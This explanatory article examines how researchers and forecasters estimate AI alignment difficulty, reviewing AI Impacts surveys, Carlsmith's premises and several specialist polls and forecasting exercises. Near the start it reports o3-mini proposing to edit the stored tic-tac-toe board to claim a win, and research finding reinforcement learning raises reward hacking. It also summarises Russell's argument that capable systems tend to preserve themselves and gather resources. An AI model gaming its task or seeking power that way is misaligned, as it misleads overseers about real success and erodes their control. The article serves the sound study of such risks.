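# How hard researchers and forecasters expect AI alignment to be

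## What a question about alignment difficulty can ask

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Nobody knows how hard this will be for the advanced systems that AI companies are trying to build. AI Impacts, a research group that polls researchers who publish machine learning papers, ran its first survey in 2016, and specialists and forecasters have since published their own numerical estimates of the difficulty. The estimates differ enormously, partly because people disagree and partly because they were answering different questions.

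### What alignment means

A game of tic-tac-toe is enough to show the problem. In an experiment described in *Winning at All Cost* (2025), language models played the game in an environment where they could also edit the stored state of the board. One of them, OpenAI's o3-mini, proposed to record squares 1 and 2 as already holding its X and then to win by taking square 3. The record would show a win for X, which is what the task specified. A person who asks for a win at tic-tac-toe means one reached by legal moves. (The prompt in this case was a variant labelled "creative", which may have invited the trick.)

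Researchers call such behaviour specification gaming, or reward hacking. The system scores well on the measure its developers gave it but does something they do not want. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that newer models still do this across a range of test environments. In four pairs of open-source models, training to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%.

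An AI system can fail for reasons other than misalignment. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of a system designed to make money on the stock market. If the system loses money because it misjudged a share price, its behaviour is unintended, but the fault lies in its competence rather than its objective. Carlsmith uses "misaligned" only for unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. He also separates alignment from the much broader task of making AI turn out well for the world, since a system may do exactly what its designers intend when their intentions are bad.

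### Three meanings of "hard"

People who call alignment hard may mean that it takes a lot of technical research, or a difficult kind, to get a very capable system to do what people intend. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, gives one reason to expect a lot of research in his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Developers can find and correct faults as long as a person can read through what a system did and judge it, but they lose that check once the system's work becomes too complex for anyone to follow. Hubinger thinks current models are pretty well aligned, but he remains worried because he thinks developers have so far faced only the easy version of the problem.

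A question about difficulty can also be about whether researchers will finish the work before somebody builds a system that needs it. Twenty years of research is manageable if thirty years remain, but not if only five do. When Rob Bensinger surveyed AI safety researchers in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), he had in mind his earlier prediction that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would give a more than 10% chance to a claim that begins with the research community failing to solve "one or more technical AI safety problems". The community can fail to solve even quite modest problems if it starts late or too few people work on them.

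Many people who ask how hard alignment is have in mind the chance of catastrophe, which depends on more than the difficulty of the technical work. Hubinger points out that developers could still fail even if alignment only required training away faults they can easily detect. A very hard problem might also not lead to catastrophe if companies and governments hold back the systems that nobody knows how to align.

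People conflate the three in conversation. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. He thinks alignment has proved easier than people feared because developers can get it wrong repeatedly, survive and learn from the mistakes. His claim is about how many attempts people will get, and someone could accept it while thinking that each attempt takes a lot of work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI, fears that too little time remains for repeated attempts.

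The same article reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The figures alone do not show whether he thinks alignment is nearly solved. He may have concluded that existing methods are close to sufficient, or that humanity would probably survive without sufficient ones.

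### Four forms of answer

A **comparative rating** places alignment on a verbal scale against other problems. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts showed respondents in October 2023 a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that with a highly capable system "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". It then asked, "How hard do you think this problem is compared to other problems in AI?" The options ran from "much easier" to "much harder", and 57% of those who replied chose "harder" or "much harder".

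A rating of this kind compares the difficulty of alignment with that of other problems in AI, as each respondent sees them, so it doesn't measure absolute difficulty. If those other problems became easier, more people could answer "harder" without anyone having changed their mind about alignment. The rating also doesn't cover deadlines for solving the problem or the consequences of failing to solve it.

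A **difficulty premise** is a claim that alignment is hard in a specified sense, to which a person assigns a probability. One of the best known, by Carlsmith, concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make plans, and understand what gaining power would involve. It assumes that such systems are feasible and that there are strong incentives to build them. The question is then roughly how likely it is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy.

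The precise wording makes clear that the comparison is between two ways of building the same kind of machine, unlike AI Impacts' ranking of research problems, and that the standard covers only the inputs a system would in fact encounter. But the answer measures confidence that difficulty passes a threshold, and "much harder" leaves the threshold to the respondent. Of two people who answer 90%, one may have in mind a doubled budget and another a century of research. The probability also assumes that such systems are feasible and that there are incentives to build them. Carlsmith uses the claim as one of six premises from which he calculates a risk of catastrophe by 2070.

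With a **difficulty distribution**, a person divides 100% probability among several levels of difficulty. Hubinger's essay takes its four levels from a chart by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Olah calls the easiest level trivial and compares the others to the steam engine, the Apollo Moon programme, and P versus NP, a problem in theoretical computer science that has been open for half a century. A question in this form might be "How would you divide 100% among these four levels?"

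This form can show a kind of uncertainty that the other three do not. A researcher who is sure of the Apollo level and one who is split evenly between "trivial" and "P versus NP" hold very different views, but a single rating might put both near the middle. The weakness of this form is that its labels have no units, and people may disagree about how hard it was to develop the steam engine. The levels also describe the work but not whether anyone will complete it in time.

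An **outcome probability**, often called p(doom), is the probability of a catastrophe from AI. In its general version of the question, AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances will lead to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. This is the worst of the four forms for judging how difficult alignment is, although it relates most directly to what people fear.

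### Why two people who agree on difficulty can differ on outcome

Let H stand for "alignment is hard", in whatever sense a person has fixed, E for "alignment is not hard" in that sense, and C for catastrophe. Then

$$P(C) = P(H)\,P(C \mid H) + P(E)\,P(C \mid E)$$

where P(C | H) is the probability of catastrophe if alignment is hard. Take two people who both think it as likely as not that alignment is hard, and who both put the risk at 2% if it is not. One expects companies to press on regardless and gives a 40% chance of catastrophe in the hard case. The other expects regulators to step in and gives 6%. Their outcome probabilities are 21% and 4%, though they agree entirely about difficulty. It works the other way as well. A third person who is 80% sure that alignment is hard, and who puts the risk at 25% in the hard case and 5% otherwise, also arrives at 21%.

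An overall risk estimate therefore doesn't show how hard the forecaster expects alignment to be. When Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5% in 2021 to more than 10% in May 2022, the change alone did not show whether he had come to think alignment was harder or had changed his mind about another premise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise lists alignment difficulty as only one of the assumptions to which such estimates are highly sensitive, along with the course of AI development and the response of institutions.

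An exercise by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland gives some idea of how much the response can matter. In it, 272 experts judged 24 categories of AI risk twice, once on current trajectories and once with cost-effective precautions in place. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of the categories a more than 10% chance of catastrophe on current trajectories, and five with the precautions. Alignment was equally hard in both scenarios, and only what people did about the risks changed. Many of the categories, such as AI-enabled weapons and false information, are not mainly about alignment, and in the equation they add to the risk even when alignment is easy.

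### Credence, median and mean

The probabilities in all these exercises are credences, which express how strongly a person expects a claim to be true. They are not calculated from past cases, as an insurer's accident rate is, because there are no past cases. Carlsmith calls his own total a "highly-unstable, subjective estimate", and few others who have published such figures could honestly claim that theirs are much more reliable.

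A median or a mean can summarise many people's answers. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. If the last person answers 90% instead, the median is still 5% but the mean rises to about 22%.

Answers about catastrophe tend to be skewed in this way. When the median is 5%, an answer can be at most five points below it but up to 95 points above it, so high answers can pull the mean well above the median. The 1,321 researchers who answered AI Impacts' general question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. He also put the question to 241 language models. The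 middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, almost none were far higher, and the median (10.0%) and mean (10.2%) were nearly equal. Kauk does not treat the models' answers as independent judgments, since the models have probably absorbed published polls.

A mean far above the median means that a minority gave much higher answers than the rest. The same survey can be reported as "researchers think the risk is 5%" (the median) or "researchers think the risk is 16%" (the mean), and neither figure shows how much the researchers disagree.

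### What to check before using a number

Before relying on any of these figures, a reader should find out what the question was, what form the answer had to take, who answered and when, and how the answers were combined into one.

Estimates of AI risk are easy to misread when the question's wording, time span or conditions are left out. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median view in the AI Impacts surveys as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", but the survey question also covers a permanent loss of power that people survive. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three personal estimates of extinction. Hubinger's is more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50%, with no date attached. Marcus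 Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years, but only if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. These figures alone are not enough to rank the three by pessimism. The word "catastrophe" needs the same care, since the MIT and Queensland researchers counted any event with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

The date of a survey matters even when the wording stays the same. Scher's 10% fits the newest AI Impacts survey, but the median in 2023 was 5%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, notes that AI Impacts published the newest results in September 2026, although researchers had given their answers in December 2024.

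Surveys often differ in several ways at once. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that used an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" had been added to the question, respondents ticked ranges whereas the researchers had typed numbers, and more than two years had passed. The effects of these differences can't be separated from this comparison alone.

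When survey answers are combined by taking medians, the results may not add up to 100%, even if each person's answers do. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked researchers to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact from machines that outperform people at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The five means add up to 100%, but the five medians, which are 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, add up to 75%. Treating the medians as the typical researcher's view therefore leaves a quarter of the probability unaccounted for.

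## Reading the surveys of machine learning researchers

AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 survey, 57% rated alignment "harder" or "much harder" than other problems in AI. Katja Grace, who leads the group, has kept nearly all the questions the same. One is directly about how hard alignment is, and several others are similar enough that people mistake them for it.

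### Whom AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts writes to every researcher who has recently published at certain leading machine learning venues and whose email address it can find, whether or not they know about alignment. For the first two surveys it used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. Most of the people AI Impacts reaches work on something other than alignment. In its *FAQ* on the method, Grace reports that only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 described the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest.

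The first survey had 352 respondents and the second 738, according to AI Impacts' page on the newest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. For the third, AI Impacts found addresses for 20,066 authors. In a pilot, it offered payment to 1,003 of them and nothing to another 1,003. After comparing the response rates, it decided to offer everyone $50. About 1,600 messages never arrived. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

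In December 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. Portfolio reports that 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. The group thinks this sample probably has too few researchers from the companies building the most advanced models, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

The invitation to the 2023 survey gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. This limits, but can't eliminate, the bias that the low response rate could cause.

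Only 1,274 of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 rated the difficulty of alignment, mainly because AI Impacts keeps the survey short by showing most questions to a random fraction of respondents. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. With 1,274 answers, the sampling error on the 57% is about three percentage points either way. A larger source of doubt is how respondents interpreted the question.

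### The problem that respondents rated

The "problem" in the difficulty question is the one Stuart Russell described in a 2014 passage. Russell is concerned about machines' ability to make high-quality decisions, not about the idea that they might become dangerous by becoming conscious. Quality here means how well an action can be expected to score on the system's objective. He gives two reasons for worry. The first is that the objective may not match human values, which are very difficult to pin down. The second is that any sufficiently capable system will tend to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with whatever task it has.

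The passage goes on to a point about optimisation. Suppose a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. The system will then often push the other variables to extreme values. A small invented case shows why. A maintenance department has 100 hours a week to divide between repairs, *r*, and safety checks, *s*, and its manager tells a scheduling system to maximise repairs:

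$$\max\; r \quad \text{subject to} \quad r + s = 100,\;\; r \ge 0,\;\; s \ge 0$$

The solution is *r* = 100 and *s* = 0. Safety checks disappear, though nobody asked for that, because each hour spent on them is an hour less of repairs, and the objective counts only repairs. The manager can fix this schedule by adding safety checks to the objective, but that only works for things somebody remembers to add.

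The passage contains at least two problems. One is stating what people value, and the other is the tendency of capable systems to hold on to power and resources. A respondent who ticked "harder" may have had either in mind. The first problem is also broader than alignment in the sense of getting a system to do what its developers or users intend. Because people disagree about values, somebody could think it nearly impossible to align a machine with the values of the human race but fairly easy to build one that does what its user wants. That person would have answered "much harder", and a reader who cares about the narrower task would misread the answer.

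The phrase "other problems in AI" is similarly loose. Some of those problems looked very hard in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the combined forecast in the same survey gave AI systems an even chance of proving publishable theorems within 22 years, and of solving long-standing open problems in mathematics within 27. But the question doesn't specify whether to compare alignment with the hardest problems in the field or with typical ones, and calling it harder than a typical problem is a much weaker claim than calling it harder than the hardest ones.

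### The answers

After the passage, AI Impacts asked whether the argument points at an important problem. It also asked how valuable it is to work on that problem today and how hard the problem is, both compared with other problems in AI. These are the answers from October 2023, from the highest rating to the lowest.

| Important problem? (1,322 answers) | Value of working on it today (1,321 answers) | Difficulty (1,274 answers) |
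|---|---|---|
| Among the most important in the field: 13% | Much more valuable: 9% | Much harder: 21% |
| Very important: 41% | More valuable: 22% | Harder: 36% |
| Moderately important: 32% | As valuable: 39% | As hard: 30% |
| Not an important problem: 9% | Less valuable: 22% | Easier: 10% |
| Not a real problem: 5% | Much less valuable: 8% | Much easier: 3% |

Respondents who rated alignment harder than other problems outnumbered those who rated it easier by more than four to one. Still, 43% did not rate it harder, so this is a majority view but not a consensus.

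Opinion on the other two questions changed a lot after the first survey. In 2016, according to the summary in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), two thirds of respondents thought the problem at least moderately important, and a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems. By 2023 the shares were 86% and 70%. The 2016 summary has no figure for difficulty, so the 57%, which comes from a single month in 2023, doesn't show whether researchers also came to think alignment harder.

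### How a problem can be harder without being more valuable to work on

Grace and colleagues summarize the 2023 answers by saying that respondents found the problem important and difficult but not more valuable to work on than others. That is accurate, but it can suggest that researchers would rather work on something else. The most common answer was "as valuable", and the rest split almost evenly, with 31% rating the problem more valuable than others and 30% less.

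A respondent who ticked "very important", "much harder" and "as valuable" was also being consistent. The value of a year's work depends on how much the problem matters and how much progress the year brings. On this view, the difficulty of alignment is a reason to rate work on it lower. If one problem matters five times as much as another, but a year of effort makes only a fifth as much progress on it, a year spent on either is worth the same.

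The word "today" also matters, because a researcher may expect the problem to become urgent but think that useful work has to wait until researchers can study the systems in question. In 2023 the combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, a milestone AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. Somebody who agreed with that date could reasonably prefer to work on something else for the next few years.

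If waiting is the main reason for low ratings, the ratings should rise as the expected date gets closer. They did rise between 2016 and 2023, while the forecast moved from 2061 to 2047. But the forecast was still 2060 in 2022, so almost all of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. If researchers already rated the work much more highly in 2022 than in 2016, shorter timelines can't be the main cause of the rise. The 2023 survey also followed a year of new chatbots and public letters about AI safety, which could have changed the ratings without changing anyone's view of when the problem will arrive.

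The published totals don't show how each respondent combined their answers. Since 57% called the problem harder and 31% called the work more valuable, at least 26% must have said "harder" without saying "more valuable". But as few as 11% could have called the problem both harder and at least very important, since 54% gave the latter answer. It would be odd if the true overlap were that small, but the totals don't establish that "most researchers think alignment is both very important and unusually hard". AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers, so readers can calculate the actual overlap.

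The boxes also gave respondents no room to explain their answers. Vael Gates's interviews with about a hundred AI researchers are a better source of reasons. The AI Impacts surveys have only a little, from a 2016 question about what people get wrong when they worry about future risks from AI. Seventy-four respondents described the misunderstandings they thought most important, and AI Impacts sorted their comments into overlapping categories. Thirteen wrote that people underestimate how far away human-level AI is at the current rate of progress. Eleven objected to the idea that AI will control people or come into conflict with them, and ten thought that people overestimate what existing systems can do. Five said that people wrongly expect AI to go outside its programming. Few of these comments on other people's mistakes bear on whether alignment is technically hard, but those about how far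 away human-level AI is fit the idea that many researchers in 2016 thought the work could wait.

Seven years later, in 2023, a majority (55% of 671 respondents) still said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". This is consistent with the high ratings for Russell's problem, because a person can accept his argument and still think that most public worry comes from misunderstanding.

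### Whether the question was asked again in 2024

It is unclear whether AI Impacts repeated the difficulty question in December 2024. The group's page for the new results doesn't mention it, and neither does Portfolio's account, the fullest description of that survey used in the sections below. AI Impacts has asked almost identical questions each time, so it probably asked this one again. But until someone finds the answers in the full report, the 57% from 2023 shouldn't be quoted as researchers' view in 2024, let alone in 2026.

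The new survey includes answers to related questions, but these can't replace a difficulty rating, because each could change while opinion on difficulty stayed the same.

### Support for more safety research

In 2016, 47% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more or much more priority than it had. The share was 70% in 2023, when only 8% wanted less, and 72% in 2024. Grace and colleagues describe the 2023 share as a slight increase on 2022, so most of the change had happened by 2022, before the release of ChatGPT brought the subject to a wide public.

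*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by another team, reports a similar result from a separate survey of machine learning researchers, in which 68% wanted AI safety to have higher priority. This is the more relevant of the two surveys to alignment because its description of safety included making systems "better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". The description also included making systems more robust and more trustworthy, so we can't separate support for alignment work from support for reliability in general.

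AI Impacts uses an even wider definition, which counts any research aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI. Its examples range from work on long-term existential risks to policy research on spreading the benefits of AI. In 2023, some respondents saw an extra example about finding and reducing bias in AI models, and they gave much the same answers as those who did not. The 72% would include anyone who wants more work on bias and none on Russell's problem, as well as anyone who thinks alignment is easy but neglected.

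Respondents also answer the question relative to what society was doing at the time. If funding for safety research doubled between two surveys and the share wanting more stayed at 70%, respondents to the second survey would be asking for a higher level of research than respondents to the first.

### Concern about wrongly set goals

The most closely related question is about how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. According to Portfolio, 46% of respondents in 2024 thought a powerful AI system with wrongly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. The spread of false information ranked highest at 83%, followed by large-scale manipulation of public opinion at 77%.

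These answers don't establish that most researchers expect alignment to be manageable. A scenario can deserve concern because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and the answers don't show which a respondent meant, as Grace and colleagues point out about the same question in 2023. False information is already a familiar problem, while a powerful system with the wrong goals can't cause harm until someone builds a powerful system. Somebody who thinks alignment is extremely hard may give that scenario a low rating because they expect no such system within thirty years, or expect companies not to deploy one they can't align.

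The 2023 survey addressed the technical question more directly by asking what some of the most advanced AI systems would be like in 2043. Between 649 and 667 people rated each of eleven traits. Grace and colleagues report that 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% that they would frequently behave in ways that surprise people. The median respondent gave even odds that the systems could be trusted to explain their own actions accurately. In a separate question about 2028, only 20% thought it more likely than not that users would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices.

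Taking actions to attain power was the only one of the eleven traits with a median below an even chance. Russell's passage depends partly on this tendency. So the typical respondent expected systems that people can't fully predict or understand, which is the half of the problem about objectives, but was more doubtful about the other half, in which systems gather power. The question was only about "at least some" systems, so the answers can't show how hard it would be to build one without these traits. They do suggest that a sceptical machine learning researcher is likely to dispute the part of the argument about gathering power.

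### Extinction or permanent loss of power

The most quoted result of the series is also the one least directly related to how hard alignment is. The median answer to the general question was 5% in 2022 and 2023 and 10% in 2024.

Opinion became more pessimistic, but by less than the doubling of the median suggests. The median rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. When people answer in round numbers, few answers may fall between 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other once slightly more than half of respondents say 10% or more. In 2023, the share who gave at least 10% was between 41% and 51%, depending on which of three versions of the question they saw. In 2024, it was 51% across all three versions combined, and 26% gave at least 25%.

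One of the other versions is about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", which is closer to alignment. Its median was 10% in both 2022 and 2023, with means of 20.5% and 19.4%. Different people answered the two versions, and the narrower event got a higher probability than the wider one that includes it, so small differences between these figures are probably partly due to wording.

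Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 5% in the first survey, and it was still 5% in 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Answers to the general extinction question hardly changed over the same fourteen months, so whether researchers seem to have become less pessimistic depends on the question.

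This pessimism has not produced agreement on what to do. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2024 which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Support for "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9% in a year. Some of the researchers who preferred a faster pace presumably also think that alignment is harder than the other problems in their field.

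## Reading the estimates of alignment specialists and forecasters

People who work on alignment and forecasters with good records on other subjects have answered smaller surveys than AI Impacts', with different questions. Most of their answers are outcome probabilities or judgments about whether the research will be finished in time, so working out what they imply about difficulty takes some care.

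### Bensinger's two questions

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He wrote directly to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He reached the rest through contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

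Both questions ask for the probability that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been, but for different reasons. In the research question, the cause is "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". In the intentions question, it is AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The mean answer was about 30% for the research question and 40% for the intentions question, and the medians were 20% and 30%. Individual answers in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* varied widely, with one respondent giving about 2% to both questions and another giving more than 95% to both.

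The intentions question measures the probability of an outcome, which could include a case where researchers have worked out how to align a system but a careless company ignores them. The research question is a closer measure of difficulty because it covers only losses that more research would have prevented. Bensinger asked respondents to compare our world with an otherwise identical one where ten thousand top researchers spend the equivalent of 200 years on technical safety. They do this well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the work people do. Someone who thinks alignment needs little research should expect the two worlds to turn out much the same. A high answer suggests the respondent thinks alignment needs more technical work than it will get.

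A low answer is harder to interpret. The research question asks, roughly, for

$$R = P(\text{loss} \mid \text{expected research}) - P(\text{loss} \mid \text{enormous effort})$$

Suppose one person thinks alignment is easy and puts these two probabilities at 3% and 1%. Another thinks it is hard but solvable and says 50% and 5%, and a third thinks it is nearly impossible and says 90% and 85%. Their answers to the research question are the differences, 2%, 45% and 5%, so the person who thinks alignment is nearly impossible gives almost as low an answer as the person who thinks it is easy. Bensinger anticipated this, which is one reason he asked both questions. One respondent, who gave 26% to the research question and 66% to the intentions question, explained the gap partly by the possibility that alignment is impossible to solve.

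The answer also depends on whether anybody uses the research. Three of the respondents who left comments all answered 20% to the research question, but 20%, 50% and 90% to the intentions question. The one who said 50% thought work on deployment was very important and didn't count it as technical research. The one who said 90% thought technical research was necessary but only a small part of what the world needs to do.

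Respondents also differed in how they imagined the enormous research effort. One, who answered 15% to the research question and 30% to the other, pictured the researchers handing a blueprint to the people building AGI, who might not follow it. This respondent would have answered about 30% to both questions if the researchers had built the system themselves. Another thought that so much research might also fix failures of coordination, and so included some risk of nuclear war and climate change, which is unrelated to how hard it is to align an AI system.

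In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of researchers at five organisations would give a probability above 10% to a claim much like the research question. The answers fell short of that, with 11 of the 19 technical or strategy researchers who named one of those organisations (58%) going above 10%. Among the technical researchers alone, 10 of 15 did. The percentages are rough with so few people, but Bensinger thought they cast some doubt on his prediction, though he also suspected that opinion had shifted since 2017.

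### Whether current research is on track

In 2024, AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, asked more directly about the state of the field. It posted an open call, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, on the online forum LessWrong and offered to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible response. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report about 125 respondents. Most were under 30 and about 60% had been in the field for less than two years, although 18% were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation.

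Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They generally disagreed that alignment research is on track to solve alignment. They also generally disagreed that current research covers the range of plausible approaches well.

In a later open letter, AE Studio claims that fewer than one in ten of the "top alignment researchers" it surveyed believed that today's methods would solve the core problem before AGI. This overstates the result. Anybody who considered themselves an alignment researcher could fill in the form, so respondents were not necessarily "top" researchers. They answered on a five-point scale, and those who didn't agree may have been neutral, so the claim doesn't mean that nine in ten expected current methods to fail.

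The same researchers were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives, and Berg and colleagues describe them as hopeful or at least "explicitly not pessimistic". A researcher can expect important advances and still doubt that they will amount to a solution, so it matters whether a quoted survey question was about progress or about a solution.

AE Studio also asked respondents to predict what the rest of their field would answer. They expected their colleagues to be more pessimistic about progress than they were, and wrongly thought that most of them expected AGI within five years. A parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, found a similar mistake. Respondents thought that others in the movement would rate AI risk and other existential risks as the most promising causes, but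 according to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the movement rated global health and animal welfare higher. Bensinger had misjudged his own colleagues too. A survey is therefore a safer guide to what "the field" believes about alignment than one specialist's account.

Whether research is "on track" depends on how much work remains, how fast researchers are doing it and when it has to be finished. Most of AE Studio's respondents didn't expect AGI within five years, so an imminent deadline can't be the main reason for their doubts. They may have thought that a great deal of work remained, or that researchers were working on the wrong things. AE Studio prefers the second explanation, which also supports its own interest in neglected approaches, but disagreement with a single statement can't show which explanation is right. The survey is more than two years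 old, and Transformer reports that some researchers now think most alignment work is done.

### What specialists said in 2026

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The lowest was 5% and the highest 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more. (Critics say that the guest list favoured one school of thought, and people who choose this work are in any case likely to think the risk is high.)

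The attendees didn't agree on what counts as disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and added that the future might still be good. Others would count a loss of human control as disempowerment only if human values also lost their influence. Suppose two attendees agree about how hard alignment is, and both expect AI systems to end up in charge while preserving most of what people care about. They might still give different probabilities of disempowerment, because only one of them counts that future.

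Attendees disagreed about how well alignment was going. In memos written for the meeting, some argued that the problem could be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour of models trained by reinforcement learning. Others thought that current models were meaningfully misaligned and that the same faults in more capable models would threaten human survival. They also disagreed about whether having AI systems do the alignment research is a real strategy or only a hope. The published figures, including the median of 25%, don't show how many people took each side.

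The organisers also asked where the community should put its resources. Attendees leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, with an average of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2. When asked to pick up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% included technical safety research. Both questions were about changes to current spending, so the answers are weak evidence that specialists think the technical problem is nearly solved. A person who thinks alignment is extremely hard may prefer to put the next dollar into slowing AI down. The slight preference for spending less came almost entirely from people with longer timelines, while those who gave AGI an even chance by 2032 or earlier leaned towards spending more.

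### Forecasters and experts in one tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters forecast a range of threats to humanity. The specialists included AI researchers and people who study existential risk. Superforecasters are people selected for their accuracy on resolved questions, which in earlier projects were mostly about geopolitics. Participants worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments.

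*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports median estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe or human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' medians were 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, while the superforecasters' were 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the gap was much wider for AI, and months of discussion did little to close it.

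These are outcome probabilities, so a superforecaster who gave 0.38% may have thought that alignment was easy or that AI would struggle to kill everyone. Superforecasters have also given probabilities for Carlsmith's difficulty premise, and those are more informative about alignment. Readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters simply hadn't spent long enough on the arguments. The institute designed a second exercise partly to test this.

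### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute put together two groups of eleven people. The sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected each of them to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The institute began its search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

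The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with somebody from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. A crux here is a question, usually one that would resolve by 2030, whose answer would change what a person believes about the risk by 2100. Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and the institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions.

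The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but not entirely because of the debate. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of those six cited the response of policymakers and the public to AI risk as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments had begun to pay attention. By the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other would have put them, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

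This exercise counted an outcome as an "existential catastrophe" only if humanity died out or its population or economy collapsed almost completely for a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous wouldn't count, though it could count as disempowerment in the Summit survey. The concerned group's 20% and the Summit's 25% are therefore answers to different questions, and their similarity doesn't show that the two groups were similarly worried.

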